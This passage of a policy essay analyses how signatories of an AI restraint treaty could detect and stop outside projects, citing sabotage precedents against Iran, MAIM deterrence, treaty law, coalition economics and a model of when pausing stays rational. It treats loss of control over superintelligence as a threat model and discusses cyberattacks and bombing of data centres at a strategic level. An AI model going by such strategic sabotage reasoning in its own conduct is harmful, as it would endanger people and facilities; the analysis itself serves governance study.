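| Electricity records | Firms in countries whose utilities cooperate | Holdout states, and anyone using little power |
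| Intelligence and defectors | Projects with many employees | Small, loyal groups |

### Responses in order of force

The mildest response is to cut off supplies. Signatories can immediately stop selling chips to the outsider, and the owner of a rented cluster can lock out a tenant within minutes. Neither step affects chips the outsider already owns.

Sanctions take longer to work. Signatories can restrict trade, freeze assets and refuse visas, but the target government then has to decide that the project isn't worth the penalties. The United Nations first imposed sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme in December 2006, and Iran didn't agree to an interim limit on it until November 2013. Similar sanctions have never stopped North Korea's nuclear programme.

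Cyber interdiction means hacking to disrupt training or to disable the equipment that powers and cools the chips. Existing sites are probably vulnerable. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a finding by Gladstone AI, a consultancy to the US government, that relatively cheap attacks could disable leading data centres for months. A project that needs years could survive several such attacks.

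The most forceful response is to seize or bomb the chips. The treaty draft allows this as a last resort, normally after the milder measures and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or change the regime.

If the outsider is a firm, collective or fringe group, the host government can do all this with ordinary police, so most of the response time may go into persuading that government.

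### What force did to Iran's nuclear programme

MIRI cites the repeated sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent for dealing with a country that defies an AI agreement. Iran belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had admitted inspectors, so its attackers knew more about their targets than signatories would know about a holdout state.

Around 2009 and 2010, a computer worm called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. Iran replaced them, and its production of enriched uranium kept growing. Assassins killed several of its nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2020. In April 2021, days after an explosion cut the power at the Natanz enrichment plant, Iran began enriching uranium to 60%, close to the level needed for weapons.

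In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Natanz and other Iranian nuclear sites. The Pentagon estimated that this set the programme back one to two years, while a leaked early American intelligence assessment estimated only months. Just before the attacks, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. After the attacks, it suspended cooperation with inspectors, who could not verify in the following months what had become of the stockpile.

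The attacks destroyed equipment and delayed Iran's program, but Iran kept much of its expertise, and outsiders knew less about its stockpile afterward. Signatories that bomb an AI site should therefore expect to take longer to detect the next one.

An AI project would be easier to set back than Iran's nuclear programme in one respect. Iran makes its own centrifuges, but most holdouts could not replace their AI chips while the supply cut-off lasted. But bombing a data centre does not destroy a trained model if copies of its weights exist elsewhere.

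### Three projects put to the test

The table applies the test to a large state site, a rented cluster and a network of scattered computers. The state site belongs to a middle power that is cut off from new chips and builds in 20 months, the time Horinger's first building took. The firm renting the cluster is the established one from the earlier example. The nearer loss-of-control line is 6 months of progress beyond today's best models. All the detection times are guesses, and so are the response times for force and for legal action against the network.

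| Project and response | Detection | Response | Matching 2026 models | Nearer loss-of-control line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, disabled by force | 12 months | 6 months | 21 months: contained | 5.5 years: contained |
| The same site, under sanctions alone | 12 months | 7 years | 21 months: not contained | 5.5 years: not contained |
| 50,000 rented H100-equivalents, cut off at once | 1 month | 1 day | 66 days: contained | 5 years: contained |
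| The same cluster, after 90 days' notice | 1 month | 3 months | 66 days: not contained | 5 years: contained |
| Scattered network equal to 10,000 H100s, recruiting openly | 1 month | 12 months | 3 years: contained | Decades: contained |

Signatories could probably see the state site in time, so stopping it would depend on whether they would use force. But if the line were 24 months away, the state would need more than 13 years to reach it, and even sanctions as slow as those on Iran could work. A smaller site is harder to contain. A state that put 10,000 chips in an existing building could match 2026 models in little more than a year, leaving almost no time to respond if detection took twelve months.

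The rented cluster is easy to stop but may be noticed too late. The White House accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on chips in Thailand the same month the model came out, when training was over or nearly over. A one-month detection time therefore depends on data-centre owners having to report large customers when they start, and on somebody checking the reports.

Whether a scattered network would be caught in time depends mostly on whether it recruits in public. In April 2026 MIRI tightened its definition of a registrable cluster to cover scattered hardware. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) argues that a secret network large enough for frontier training would need tens of thousands of sites and technicians to visit each one, and that some of the technicians would talk. That is plausible, but nobody knows how soon they would do so. If a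 training run takes three years and prosecutors need one year to shut it down, someone has to talk within the first two years.

The network is harder to stop in time if its members only want to train a published model further. The computers Nous Research used could reach MIRI's limit for such training in 37 days, and few courts act that fast.

### Whether threatening sabotage is enough

Signatories would rarely need to use force if the threat of it kept outsiders from starting. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that such threats already restrain the great powers. A country that built a superintelligence could use it to dominate its rivals, or could lose control of it and destroy them, so the rivals would sabotage the project before it finished. They could do so because data centres are large and fragile, and putting one deep underground would take three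 to five times as long as building it normally. Each country expects this and so holds back. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

They propose to make it more stable by agreeing in advance on the order in which attacks would escalate, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections. They don't expect threats to work on terrorists and other rogue actors, who are less predictable, and would instead keep chips and dangerous models away from them. They also say satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres, but this is true only of larger ones.

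David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, doubts that a government could tell when a rival had gone too far. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as the threshold, but this looks much like ordinary software work from outside and might lead to superintelligence too quickly for anyone to respond. Abecassis also thinks sabotage would only delay a project. He estimates that Stuxnet affected about 11% of the centrifuges it could have, and in the war games he has seen, sabotage slowed AI development but never halted it. A country that expects to gain world dominance would accept a delay, so its rivals would have to threaten something worse, such as a wider war. He recommends setting the threshold much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large numbers.

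Governments could also attack by mistake. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a scenario in which American analysts see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a race to superintelligence. Analysts might also miss a real advance that needs few chips. Senior officials in two American administrations said that DeepSeek's R1 had surprised them. The 2003 invasion of Iraq, over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist, shows how much harm a false alarm can do.

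In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that a country loses its project whether it abandons the work or a rival destroys it, so it may as well carry on and hope to avoid attack.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that most projections allow months or years between automated research and superintelligence, and that poor information would make any race dangerous, with or without their proposals. They add that threats can work without specifying exactly what would trigger them. American generals have never said precisely which cyberattacks would bring nuclear retaliation, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. A country that protects its project against sabotage also has less to spend on research.

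A restraint agreement would answer some of these objections. Its limits on chips and training are early and countable, as Abecassis recommends. The RAND objection is weaker when a holdout state can't buy replacement chips, because the state would lose hardware it could otherwise use for permitted work. But the objection that sabotage only delays a project is still strong, because Iran recovered from Stuxnet.

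Two of the three RAND critics have proposed relying less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience, and Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also emphasises resilience. Better defences would limit the damage from an outsider that misuses AI, but would do much less against a superintelligence that nobody controls.

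### The law on states that have not signed

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no duties for a state that hasn't consented to it, however many other countries sign. A holdout state that trains a model the agreement forbids therefore does not breach the agreement, and signatories need some other legal basis for acting against it.

States hardly need a legal justification for the mildest measures. They can generally choose whom to sell chips to, and trade agreements usually have exceptions for national security. Most sanctions are also lawful. The legality of cyber interdiction is more doubtful, since it interferes inside another country and may count as force if it destroys equipment.

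The United Nations Charter forbids force against another state unless the Security Council authorises it or it is used in self-defence, which Article 51 allows "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments think this covers an attack that is about to happen, but training a model is not an armed attack, and signatories would struggle to prove that a catastrophe was imminent. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike.

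*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* bases its protective actions on Article 51 of the UN Charter, arguing that superintelligence would threaten everyone and might arrive too fast for states to wait before acting. Its authors say they are not well versed in international law. Members would promise not to treat such actions as aggression, but that promise would not bind the country under attack. The draft also keeps former members subject to protective actions, but a state that had withdrawn could argue that its consent ended when it left.

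The Security Council could provide a firmer basis, because its decisions can bind every UN member. In 2004 it required all states, including those that had never joined the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, to keep such weapons from non-state groups. A similar resolution on AI could oblige permissive jurisdictions to act against firms and collectives, and another could authorise force against a holdout. Even if the United States and China voted for these resolutions, Russia, Britain or France could veto them, and a veto would be likely if one of those three were the holdout.

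### When the outsider has nuclear weapons

Nine states have nuclear weapons. If the United States and China signed the agreement, the other seven (Russia, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea) could stay out. Bombing a data centre in one of them might start a nuclear war.

Nuclear weapons don't prevent every attack. India and Pakistan bombed each other's territory in May 2025, and Ukraine has struck Russian bases that house nuclear-capable bombers. But the United States, which considered bombing North Korea's main reactor in 1994, has not attacked North Korean nuclear sites since the country first tested a bomb in 2006. The MIRI researcher who estimated the number of hidden chips thinks that leaders who feared extinction would threaten to destroy another country's AI infrastructure even if that country might retaliate. A nuclear-armed government might not believe the threat,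 particularly if it thought the danger from AI was exaggerated.

Cyber interdiction becomes more dangerous too. A government that finds hackers in its power grid may not know whether they are targeting a data centre or preparing to attack its nuclear forces.

An assessor should therefore work out whether a nuclear-armed outsider can be contained without physical force. On the earlier estimates, a sanctioned state with 10,000 chips would need 21 years to reach the nearer loss-of-control line, so sanctions might work in time. A middle power with 100,000 chips would need about four years once its site was running, so sanctions would probably be too slow. For a nuclear-armed state, the supply cut-off has to begin before it has collected 100,000 chips.

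## Persuading or pressing outsiders to join

Signatories would have fewer outsiders to watch and threaten if more states joined. But a state that wants the agreement to exist may still prefer to free-ride, staying out and leaving the burdens to others, because the agreement protects it either way. A state outside the agreement doesn't have to admit inspectors or close laboratories, and its firms can sell services that members' firms are not allowed to sell. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects small countries to hesitate most. Monitoring costs are large relative to their economies, and they are highest at the beginning, when there are many outsiders to watch and few members to share the work.

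### Why demanding treaties attract few members

No authority above states can make them keep a treaty, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member would do better by leaving and no outsider by joining. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that when many countries share a resource, such treaties achieve little more than the countries would have achieved without them.

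A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose there are ten identical countries. Each unit of effort by any of them is worth 1 to every country, and an effort of q costs the country that makes it q²/2. A country that considers only itself chooses an effort of 1, so if all ten do this, each ends up with 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. If they cooperate fully, each makes an effort of 10 and ends up with 100 − 50 = 50. But if one country leaves and the other nine continue to cooperate among themselves, the one that left gets

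9 × 9 + 1 − 0.5 = 81.5

In a model with ten countries, each country would like the other nine to cooperate without it. Groups of more than three always break up, however many countries the model includes. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, calls this the small coalition paradox and reports that nearly all studies of climate treaties find it.

AI restraint fits this model only partly. A country that ignores a climate treaty makes a shared problem slightly worse, whereas one that crosses the loss-of-control line could undo everyone else's effort and destroy itself. If a government believes this, it has a reason not to cross the line even without a treaty, but it would still be tempted to avoid the inspections and keep its AI industry. If a government doesn't believe this, it has a stronger reason to stay out of the treaty, because it could overtake the leaders while they hold back.

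Finke assumes that signatories would fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. This is a reasonable assumption about states willing to negotiate such an agreement, but a poor one about the states that have to be persuaded.

### Climate clubs

Nordhaus proposes a climate club that would make free-riding expensive. Members agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff is meant to make countries join and does not depend on how much carbon went into the goods.

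In his example, the other rich countries have joined and the United States is deciding whether to. The carbon price is $25 a ton, and the figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| Tariff on non-members | US joins | US stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Without a tariff, the United States would spend $11.9 billion on cutting emissions if it joined, and would avoid $10.7 billion of climate damage. If it stayed out, it would spend only $0.3 billion and still avoid $7.3 billion of damage, mostly because of other countries' cuts. With the tariff, joining becomes the better choice, because the United States would lose $15.6 billion through trade as an outsider but gain $36.7 billion as a member by charging the tariff to others.

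Nordhaus then let 15 regions choose whether to join, and none did without a tariff. With a target carbon price of $25 a ton, a 3% tariff was enough to achieve all the possible gains from cooperation. At $100 a ton, most regions chose to pay the tariff unless it was very high. With medium tariffs, so few regions joined that the $100 target produced a lower average carbon price than a $50 target. An AI agreement could have the same problem. A near-total halt like MIRI's would require much larger penalties than an agreement that lets members keep improving their models, such as Plan A before its pause.

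Penalties look easier in the model than they would be for AI, because in the model outsiders never retaliate and members profit from the tariffs they charge. By contrast, a country that refuses to sell chips loses the sale. Barrett (2008) warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that threats usually become less believable as they become more severe, and that using trade penalties to enforce an unfair treaty could start a trade war.

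### How the Montreal Protocol reached every country

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best example of a trade threat that worked. It phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The original text of the UN Environment Programme's *Article 4* required members to ban imports of these chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. From 1993, developing countries that had joined could not export the chemicals to non-members. Members were also to ban imports of products containing them.

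A country outside the treaty therefore risked losing both its suppliers and its customers, and the risk grew with each new member. Barrett says members never had to impose the restrictions. Countries believed the threat because carrying it out would have benefited members by stopping CFC production from moving abroad.

Members also paid poor countries to join. Developing countries got easier limits at first but had to reach the same end point as rich ones. From 1990 a fund covered their costs of complying, and rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion to it by July 2007. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after members had agreed to create the fund. By 2009 every country in the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

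Nordhaus leaves payments between members out of his model because they can make a coalition unstable. If three countries share a gain of 300 equally, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and then somebody can propose another split. The Montreal fund avoided much of this bargaining. It paid the costs of complying, and rich countries contributed according to the scale already used for the United Nations budget. A fund for AI inspections could work the same way. Shares of the wealth from AI, which Plan A promises to countries that join, would be much harder to settle.

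The Montreal Protocol had other advantages that an AI agreement would lack. Replacing CFCs was fairly cheap, and the companies that made CFCs were best placed to make the replacements. An AI developer forbidden to train a stronger model has no equally profitable substitute to sell.

The ozone layer can also survive some cheating. From about 2013, factories in eastern China secretly released thousands of tons of a banned CFC each year. Scientists detected the gas in the air, Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. The ozone layer continued to recover. If a secret AI project ran for that long, a crackdown might come too late.

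### Why four states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty built bombs

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, has 191 parties. It lets the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons, while all other members give up the right to build them and accept inspections. In return, the treaty offered them help with civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would pursue disarmament. They also gained some assurance that their neighbours would not build bombs.

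India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined in 1985 and withdrew in 2003. Some of the dates below are estimates, because Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons and Pakistan was able to build them long before it tested one.

| State | Weapons work began | First bomb | Main outside help | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 1957 | About 1967 | French reactor and plutonium plant, Norwegian heavy water | Hostile neighbours |
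| India | 1964 | Test in 1974 | Canadian reactor, American heavy water | China's bomb, and status |
| Pakistan | 1972 | By the late 1980s; tests in 1998 | Centrifuge designs stolen from the Netherlands, Chinese bomb design | India |
| North Korea | About 1980 | Test in 2006 | Soviet training and research reactor, later Pakistani centrifuge technology | Fear of attack |

All four wanted protection or status, which help with nuclear power stations could not give them. Other countries gave up weapons programmes when they had protection. In the 1970s the United States made South Korea abandon a secret programme by threatening the alliance that South Korea depended on. South Africa built six bombs but dismantled them as the threats around it faded, and it joined the treaty in 1991.

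An offer of AI services could fail in the same way with a government that wants AI for its security. It would need to know that the United States and China would not use their lead against it, and a promise might not be enough. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in return for assurances from Russia and others, and Russia later invaded it.

Much of the outside help in the table began as civilian cooperation. Canada and the United States supplied India on the understanding that it would use their help peacefully. After India's 1974 test, Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, but the reactor it had supplied stayed in India and kept running. Exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their controls. In 2008, under American pressure, the group exempted India from its main restriction, so India could buy reactors and fuel without giving up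 its bombs or joining the treaty. A large country with a valuable market may reasonably expect an AI embargo against it to end with a similar exemption.

The nuclear treaty achieved a lot despite four failures. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today, and no state has used one in war since 1945. An AI agreement that failed four times might have prevented nothing, because one success by an outsider could be enough for a catastrophe. The number of members is therefore a poor measure of an AI agreement's strength. An agreement with 185 members could be less safe than one with 30, if the 30 included every state with large clusters or a part of the chip supply chain.

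### Access to supervised computing

To attract members, the MIRI Technical Governance Team would mainly offer supervised use of the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial applications. Rich members would also give poor ones technical assistance and help with monitoring costs, and the United States and China would do much of the early monitoring. States that stayed out would face the chip embargo, import bans on their AI services and, if necessary, sanctions.

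Offering a country access to a supervised cluster is safer than giving it a reactor was, because the chips can stay in a member state that is unlikely to leave, and their owner can cut off a user who breaks the rules. The cost is also manageable. At $3 per chip-hour, 100,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $2.6 billion a year. The founders could offer that much to each of ten middle powers for $26 billion a year, about two-thirds of what Anthropic alone now spends on computing and infrastructure on an annualized basis.

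However, the same arrangement makes the user dependent on the owner. A government might not want its hospitals, tax offices and companies to rely on computers that Washington or Beijing could switch off during an unrelated dispute. The founders could reduce this worry by spreading the clusters over several countries and limiting the grounds for cutting anyone off, but a host country could seize any cluster on its territory.

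### Chips for certified states

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would use access to advanced chips as an inducement. It is modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty's rule that members may export nuclear material only under international safeguards. An international agency would check whether each country properly regulated frontier AI, and countries could import large numbers of the most advanced chips only once certified.

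He argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear technology. Each product covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group's controls on goods with both civilian and military uses has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one. Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would need to participate actively in the plan. Chips also become outdated quickly, so a country that lost its certification would soon fall behind.

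That last argument is much weaker under a restraint agreement, because old chips are still useful to a country trying to reach a fixed danger threshold. A country could comply until it had 100,000 chips and then leave. Signatories could limit this risk by selling chips in small batches, or by requiring hardware that stops working without regular authorization. Belfield's plan includes developing chips that their makers or regulators could restrict remotely.

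Belfield also assumes progress will continue to depend mainly on ever more computing power. He says the case for his plan would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or distributed training advanced. Both have happened since 2024, though decentralized training runs are still far from the frontier. Access to chips probably still gives countries that want a large AI industry a strong reason to join, but it gives little reason to a country that only wants to misuse an open model.

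### Certification and import bans

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes import restrictions as well. An International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies, and each country would regulate its own firms. Members would refuse to export AI inputs, such as advanced chips, to uncertified countries and would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from those countries.

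Aviation offers a partial precedent. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards, and the United States can ban a country's airlines if the country's regulator does not meet them. This gives the airlines a reason to press their government to comply. Under an AI agreement, firms that sell mainly to members might press their governments in the same way.

The most useful idea from Trager and colleagues is to make enforcement a condition of certification. Normally each member hopes others will bear the cost of punishing an outsider. Under this rule, a member that kept trading with the outsider would risk losing its own certification, so members could safely avoid enforcing the rules only if they acted together. Trager and colleagues admit that this could make the agreement fragile. If one important market left, other members might follow rather than give up trade with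 it.

The import ban is less convincing. The Montreal Protocol's members planned to ban goods made with CFCs but no longer containing them, but experts found this impractical and the members never adopted it. A ban on goods made with AI would face a similar problem, because a customs officer can't tell whether an uncertified model helped to design a car. Members of an AI agreement could more easily ban AI services sold directly by outside firms, as MIRI proposes, though people could still download models. Export controls on chips are more practical.

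Certification would also require less of members than MIRI's treaty does. Trager and colleagues suggest licensing training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the level at which MIRI would ban them. By Nordhaus's reasoning, more countries would accept a licence requirement, but they would not be promising to stay below the danger line. Certification could still be a useful first step, because countries would set up regulators and start counting chips before anyone asked them to stop large training runs.

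A joint laboratory is another common proposal. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review several treaty proposals that would reserve the most powerful permitted models for an international institution. Membership would appeal to countries that could not build such models alone. But the laboratory would have to work closer to dangerous capabilities than anyone else, and its staff could take what they learned home. Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt an international laboratory from the limits in their own treaty.

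### What middle powers would want

These proposals mostly offer the same things to every country. Middle powers have different interests, and some have much more to bargain with than others.

The chip suppliers could ask for the most in return for joining. The Netherlands and South Korea would lose sales under a strict agreement, so they would probably want compensation or guaranteed orders. Taiwan has a harder problem, because China claims its territory and would be one of the agreement's two leaders. Taiwan's chip industry also gives other countries a reason to protect it, so money alone might not persuade Taiwan to put that industry under an organization that China helped to run.

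The Gulf states would gain less from supervised access to someone else's cluster than from the sites they are already building. They resemble the carbon-intensive economies in Nordhaus's model, which joined least often because complying cost them the most. India joined in only 53% of his cases with a tariff, compared with 83% for the European Union. For AI, India might care more about status than about the cost of complying, since it has long objected that the nuclear treaty divides the world into two classes of state. Poorer countries with few chips would give up little by joining and might be satisfied with useful AI services and help paying for inspections.

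Most of them would also want a say in decisions. MIRI has published two drafts that handle this quite differently. The draft by Scher and colleagues puts the United States and China in charge, on the grounds that fewer parties can respond faster, but allows states with significant power or influence over AI development to be added. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* gives the council 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states from different regions. The council decides by majority vote, so neither founder has a veto.

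The second version would appeal more to India or Brazil, but it is hard to imagine Washington or Beijing accepting it. Trager and colleagues suggest compromises such as weighted votes and permanent seats. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, reserves ten seats on its board for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. An AI agreement could similarly reserve seats for chip suppliers and owners of large amounts of computing power.

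Giving more countries a role in inspections could expose technological secrets. Some states are believed to have used the nuclear agency to learn such secrets, and Trager and colleagues expect that countries with weaker AI industries might try the same. The researchers would therefore leave inspecting companies to national regulators. That protects secrets, but other members would have to trust the American and Chinese regulators to restrain their own companies.

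### Whether restraint would entrench two powers

Critics can fairly say that an AI restraint agreement would preserve the lead of the two countries that created the danger. If everyone stopped today, the United States and China would keep the best models and more than four-fifths of the world's AI computing power.

Belfield accepts that his plan could look as unfair as the nuclear treaty, and that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent it. He replies that American chip controls already restrict buyers worldwide and are likely to continue, so certification would at least give those buyers a way to regain access. This is a good reply to countries that already can't buy chips, but it won't persuade those that still can.

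MIRI's draft is easier to defend to outsiders than the nuclear treaty, because its limits also apply to the founders. The nuclear treaty let five countries keep their bombs, but under MIRI's rules the United States and China could not build superintelligence either. In this respect the agreement is closer to the Montreal Protocol, which has the same end point for every country. But the founders would still decide which training runs to approve, so other countries would have reason to demand seats on the council and equal inspections of American and Chinese sites.

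Critics also argue that countries shut out of the chip market will build their own supply chain. Belfield wrote in 2024 that this was years if not decades away, and that smuggling was relatively small. Epoch AI's later estimates of smuggling into China cast doubt on the claim about smuggling. Huawei's output also shows that a determined country can build a dangerous number of chips without matching Nvidia.

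But China is an exception, and it would be a founder of the agreement. No other country is likely to build a complete supply chain by itself in the next several years. This would be less certain if South Korea and the Netherlands both stayed out, because together they control several of the hardest steps.

Belfield notes that chip controls also encourage excluded countries to find ways of training good models with less computing, which requires no factories. If they succeed and publish their methods, the embargo will have helped every other outsider too. The founders therefore have good reason to make a generous offer to countries with strong researchers, even those with few chips.

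## Deciding whether restraint is still rational

However generous its terms, an agreement will probably leave some countries and groups outside. Critics will then tell signatories that holding back is pointless. Their argument has four premises:

1. Someone outside will build dangerous AI anyway.
2. They will do it soon.
3. Their version will be worse than ours.
4. Our restraint does not slow them.

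If all four premises are true, signatories should build the AI first, as carefully as they can. But each premise can be partly true, and each is much truer of some outsiders than of others.

### Testing the premises

In American debates, the "someone" is usually China. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Some Chinese companies do. The head of Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence with over $53 billion of investment, according to Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*

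If China signs, the premise that somebody will build dangerous AI anyway has to be about another actor. Somebody will almost certainly match the best models of 2026, because open models are only about three months behind. Crossing the loss-of-control line is much harder. The unilateralist's curse suggests that if enough people are able to try, one of them probably will, but the attempt also has to succeed before anyone stops it.

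Anyone who says that outsiders will develop AI anyway is assuming that they would make the same choice whatever signatories did. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) likewise warns that foreign governments might develop AI more recklessly to keep pace with the United States.

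Whether an outsider would succeed soon depends on which outsider it is. By the earlier estimates, China would take between nine months and four years to cross the loss-of-control line, a middle power cut off from new chips would take four to twelve years, and a sanctioned state would take decades. An outsider might therefore succeed soon if the United States paused alone, but not if a US-China deal controlled the chip supply. These times get shorter every year that training methods improve.

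"Worse than ours" can mean that an outsider is more likely to lose control of its AI, or that it would keep control and use the AI to dominate everyone else. An outsider's carelessness matters only if signatories could build the same system safely, which they couldn't if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. Domination is a reasonable fear for a government, but *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that a controlled superintelligence would also give the few people running it great power over their own country, including in the United States.

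### How far a pause slows followers

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the claim that restraint does not slow rivals. A follower in the model advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so when the leader halts, the follower gains quickly at first and then slows as it runs out of things to copy. If u is the ratio of copying to own research at the moment of the halt, then

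time to catch up / original lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

A follower six months behind that took 12 months to catch up would have a u of about 3.9, which means copying supplied 80% of its progress. With an original lead of four months, the share would be 94%, and with eight months it would be 58%.

Gan worked backwards to these shares from the AI Futures Project's 12-month figure rather than measuring them, so the formula shows only what someone who expects a 12-month catch-up must believe about copying. The formula still explains why a pause can last longer than the lead. Once the follower drew level, it would have nobody to copy and would advance at about an eighth of the leader's full-speed pace.

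The full model also estimates the chance of catastrophe while AI progresses from automating software engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. It assumes a 75% chance for a single country going at full speed. With two countries, the result depends on whether the first to finish can end the danger from the other, for instance by using its AI for defence.

| | First to finish ends the danger | Danger lasts until both finish |
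|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

If both countries paused for 12 months, the figure in the first column would be 27%, hardly better than when the leader pauses alone. A deal is valuable mainly because it lets both countries pause for longer than 12 months. A leader that did so alone would lose its lead.

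The second column shows the risk of counting on being first. If the other country's project stays dangerous after the leader finishes, the leader's caution achieves little unless its safety methods spread. When the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the 94% in the table falls to 47%. Signatories can therefore make an outsider's version less dangerous by publishing safety research, provided the research doesn't also help the outsider build stronger models.

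A country can increase the danger by restraining itself in the wrong way. Gan tests a rule that slows development whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling. The rule lowers the risk from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65%, but raises the global risk from 80% to 97% if the follower keeps racing. Most of the delay comes late, when models are already very capable, so the follower nearly catches up at the most dangerous stage.

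### A rule for how long to wait

Signatories need to compare the risk of resuming with the risk of waiting. Let r be the chance of disaster if they resume now, which falls at a yearly rate of −r′ as safety work proceeds. Let h be the outsider hazard, and let d be the chance that an outsider's success is disastrous.

Suppose signatories wait a little longer, for a fraction Δ of a year. Their own risk falls by −r′ × Δ. Meanwhile an outsider causes a disaster with probability h × d × Δ, which makes things worse only if the signatories' own attempt would have gone well, a chance of 1 − r. Waiting therefore lowers the total risk while −r′ is greater than (1 − r) × h × d, or

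−r′ / (1 − r) > h × d

The left side is the yearly percentage growth in the signatories' chance of success. The signatories should wait as long as that chance grows faster than outsiders erode it. Roussel and colleagues reason similarly without an equation, and expect pausing to be rational until extra safety gains less than getting ahead of the opponent would.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that r starts at 20% and halves every five years. Suppose also that ten middle powers each have a 1% chance per year of launching a project capable of crossing the loss-of-control line, and that one in five such projects would not be stopped. Then h is about 2% a year. If half of those successes would be disastrous, h × d is 1% a year.

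At the start, r is falling by 2.8 percentage points a year. Dividing that by 0.8 gives 3.5%, well above 1%, so signatories should wait. The two sides become equal when r reaches 6.7%, after about eight years.

| Signatories resume after | Risk from resuming | Total risk, including outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 20% | 20% |
| 4 years | 11.5% | 15.0% |
| 8 years | 6.6% | 13.8% |
| 12 years | 3.8% | 14.7% |
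| 20 years | 1.3% | 19.2% |

Signatories don't need to find the exact best date, since resuming after four years or after twelve is only about one point worse than resuming after eight. But waiting more than 21 years would be worse than not waiting at all.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. If signatories also fear losing power, they can count a controlled but dominant outsider as some fraction w of a disaster and replace d with d + (1 − d) × w.

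| Change to the example | Waiting pays for | Total risk at that point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 years | 13.8% |
| h doubles | 3.3 years | 18.2% |
| r takes ten years to halve | 6.7 years | 18.2% |
| Safety work stalls at once | 0 years | 20% |
| Domination by an outsider is half as bad as disaster | 5.2 years | 16.5%, counting lost power |
| Domination is as bad as disaster | 3.3 years | 18.2%, counting lost power |
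| h × d starts at zero and rises by 0.25 points a year | 5.6 years | 12.7% |

The last row is probably the most realistic, because no middle power could finish in the first few years, but better training methods would make success easier later. In that case, an agreement would protect its members best at the beginning, and they would gain most from rapid safety work during that period.

If safety work stalls for good, each further year of waiting adds risk with no benefit. That would be a strong argument for resuming, unless signatories were willing never to build the AI. A permanent ban avoids the 20% risk, but at 1% a year, the cumulative risk from outsiders would reach 20% after about 22 years.

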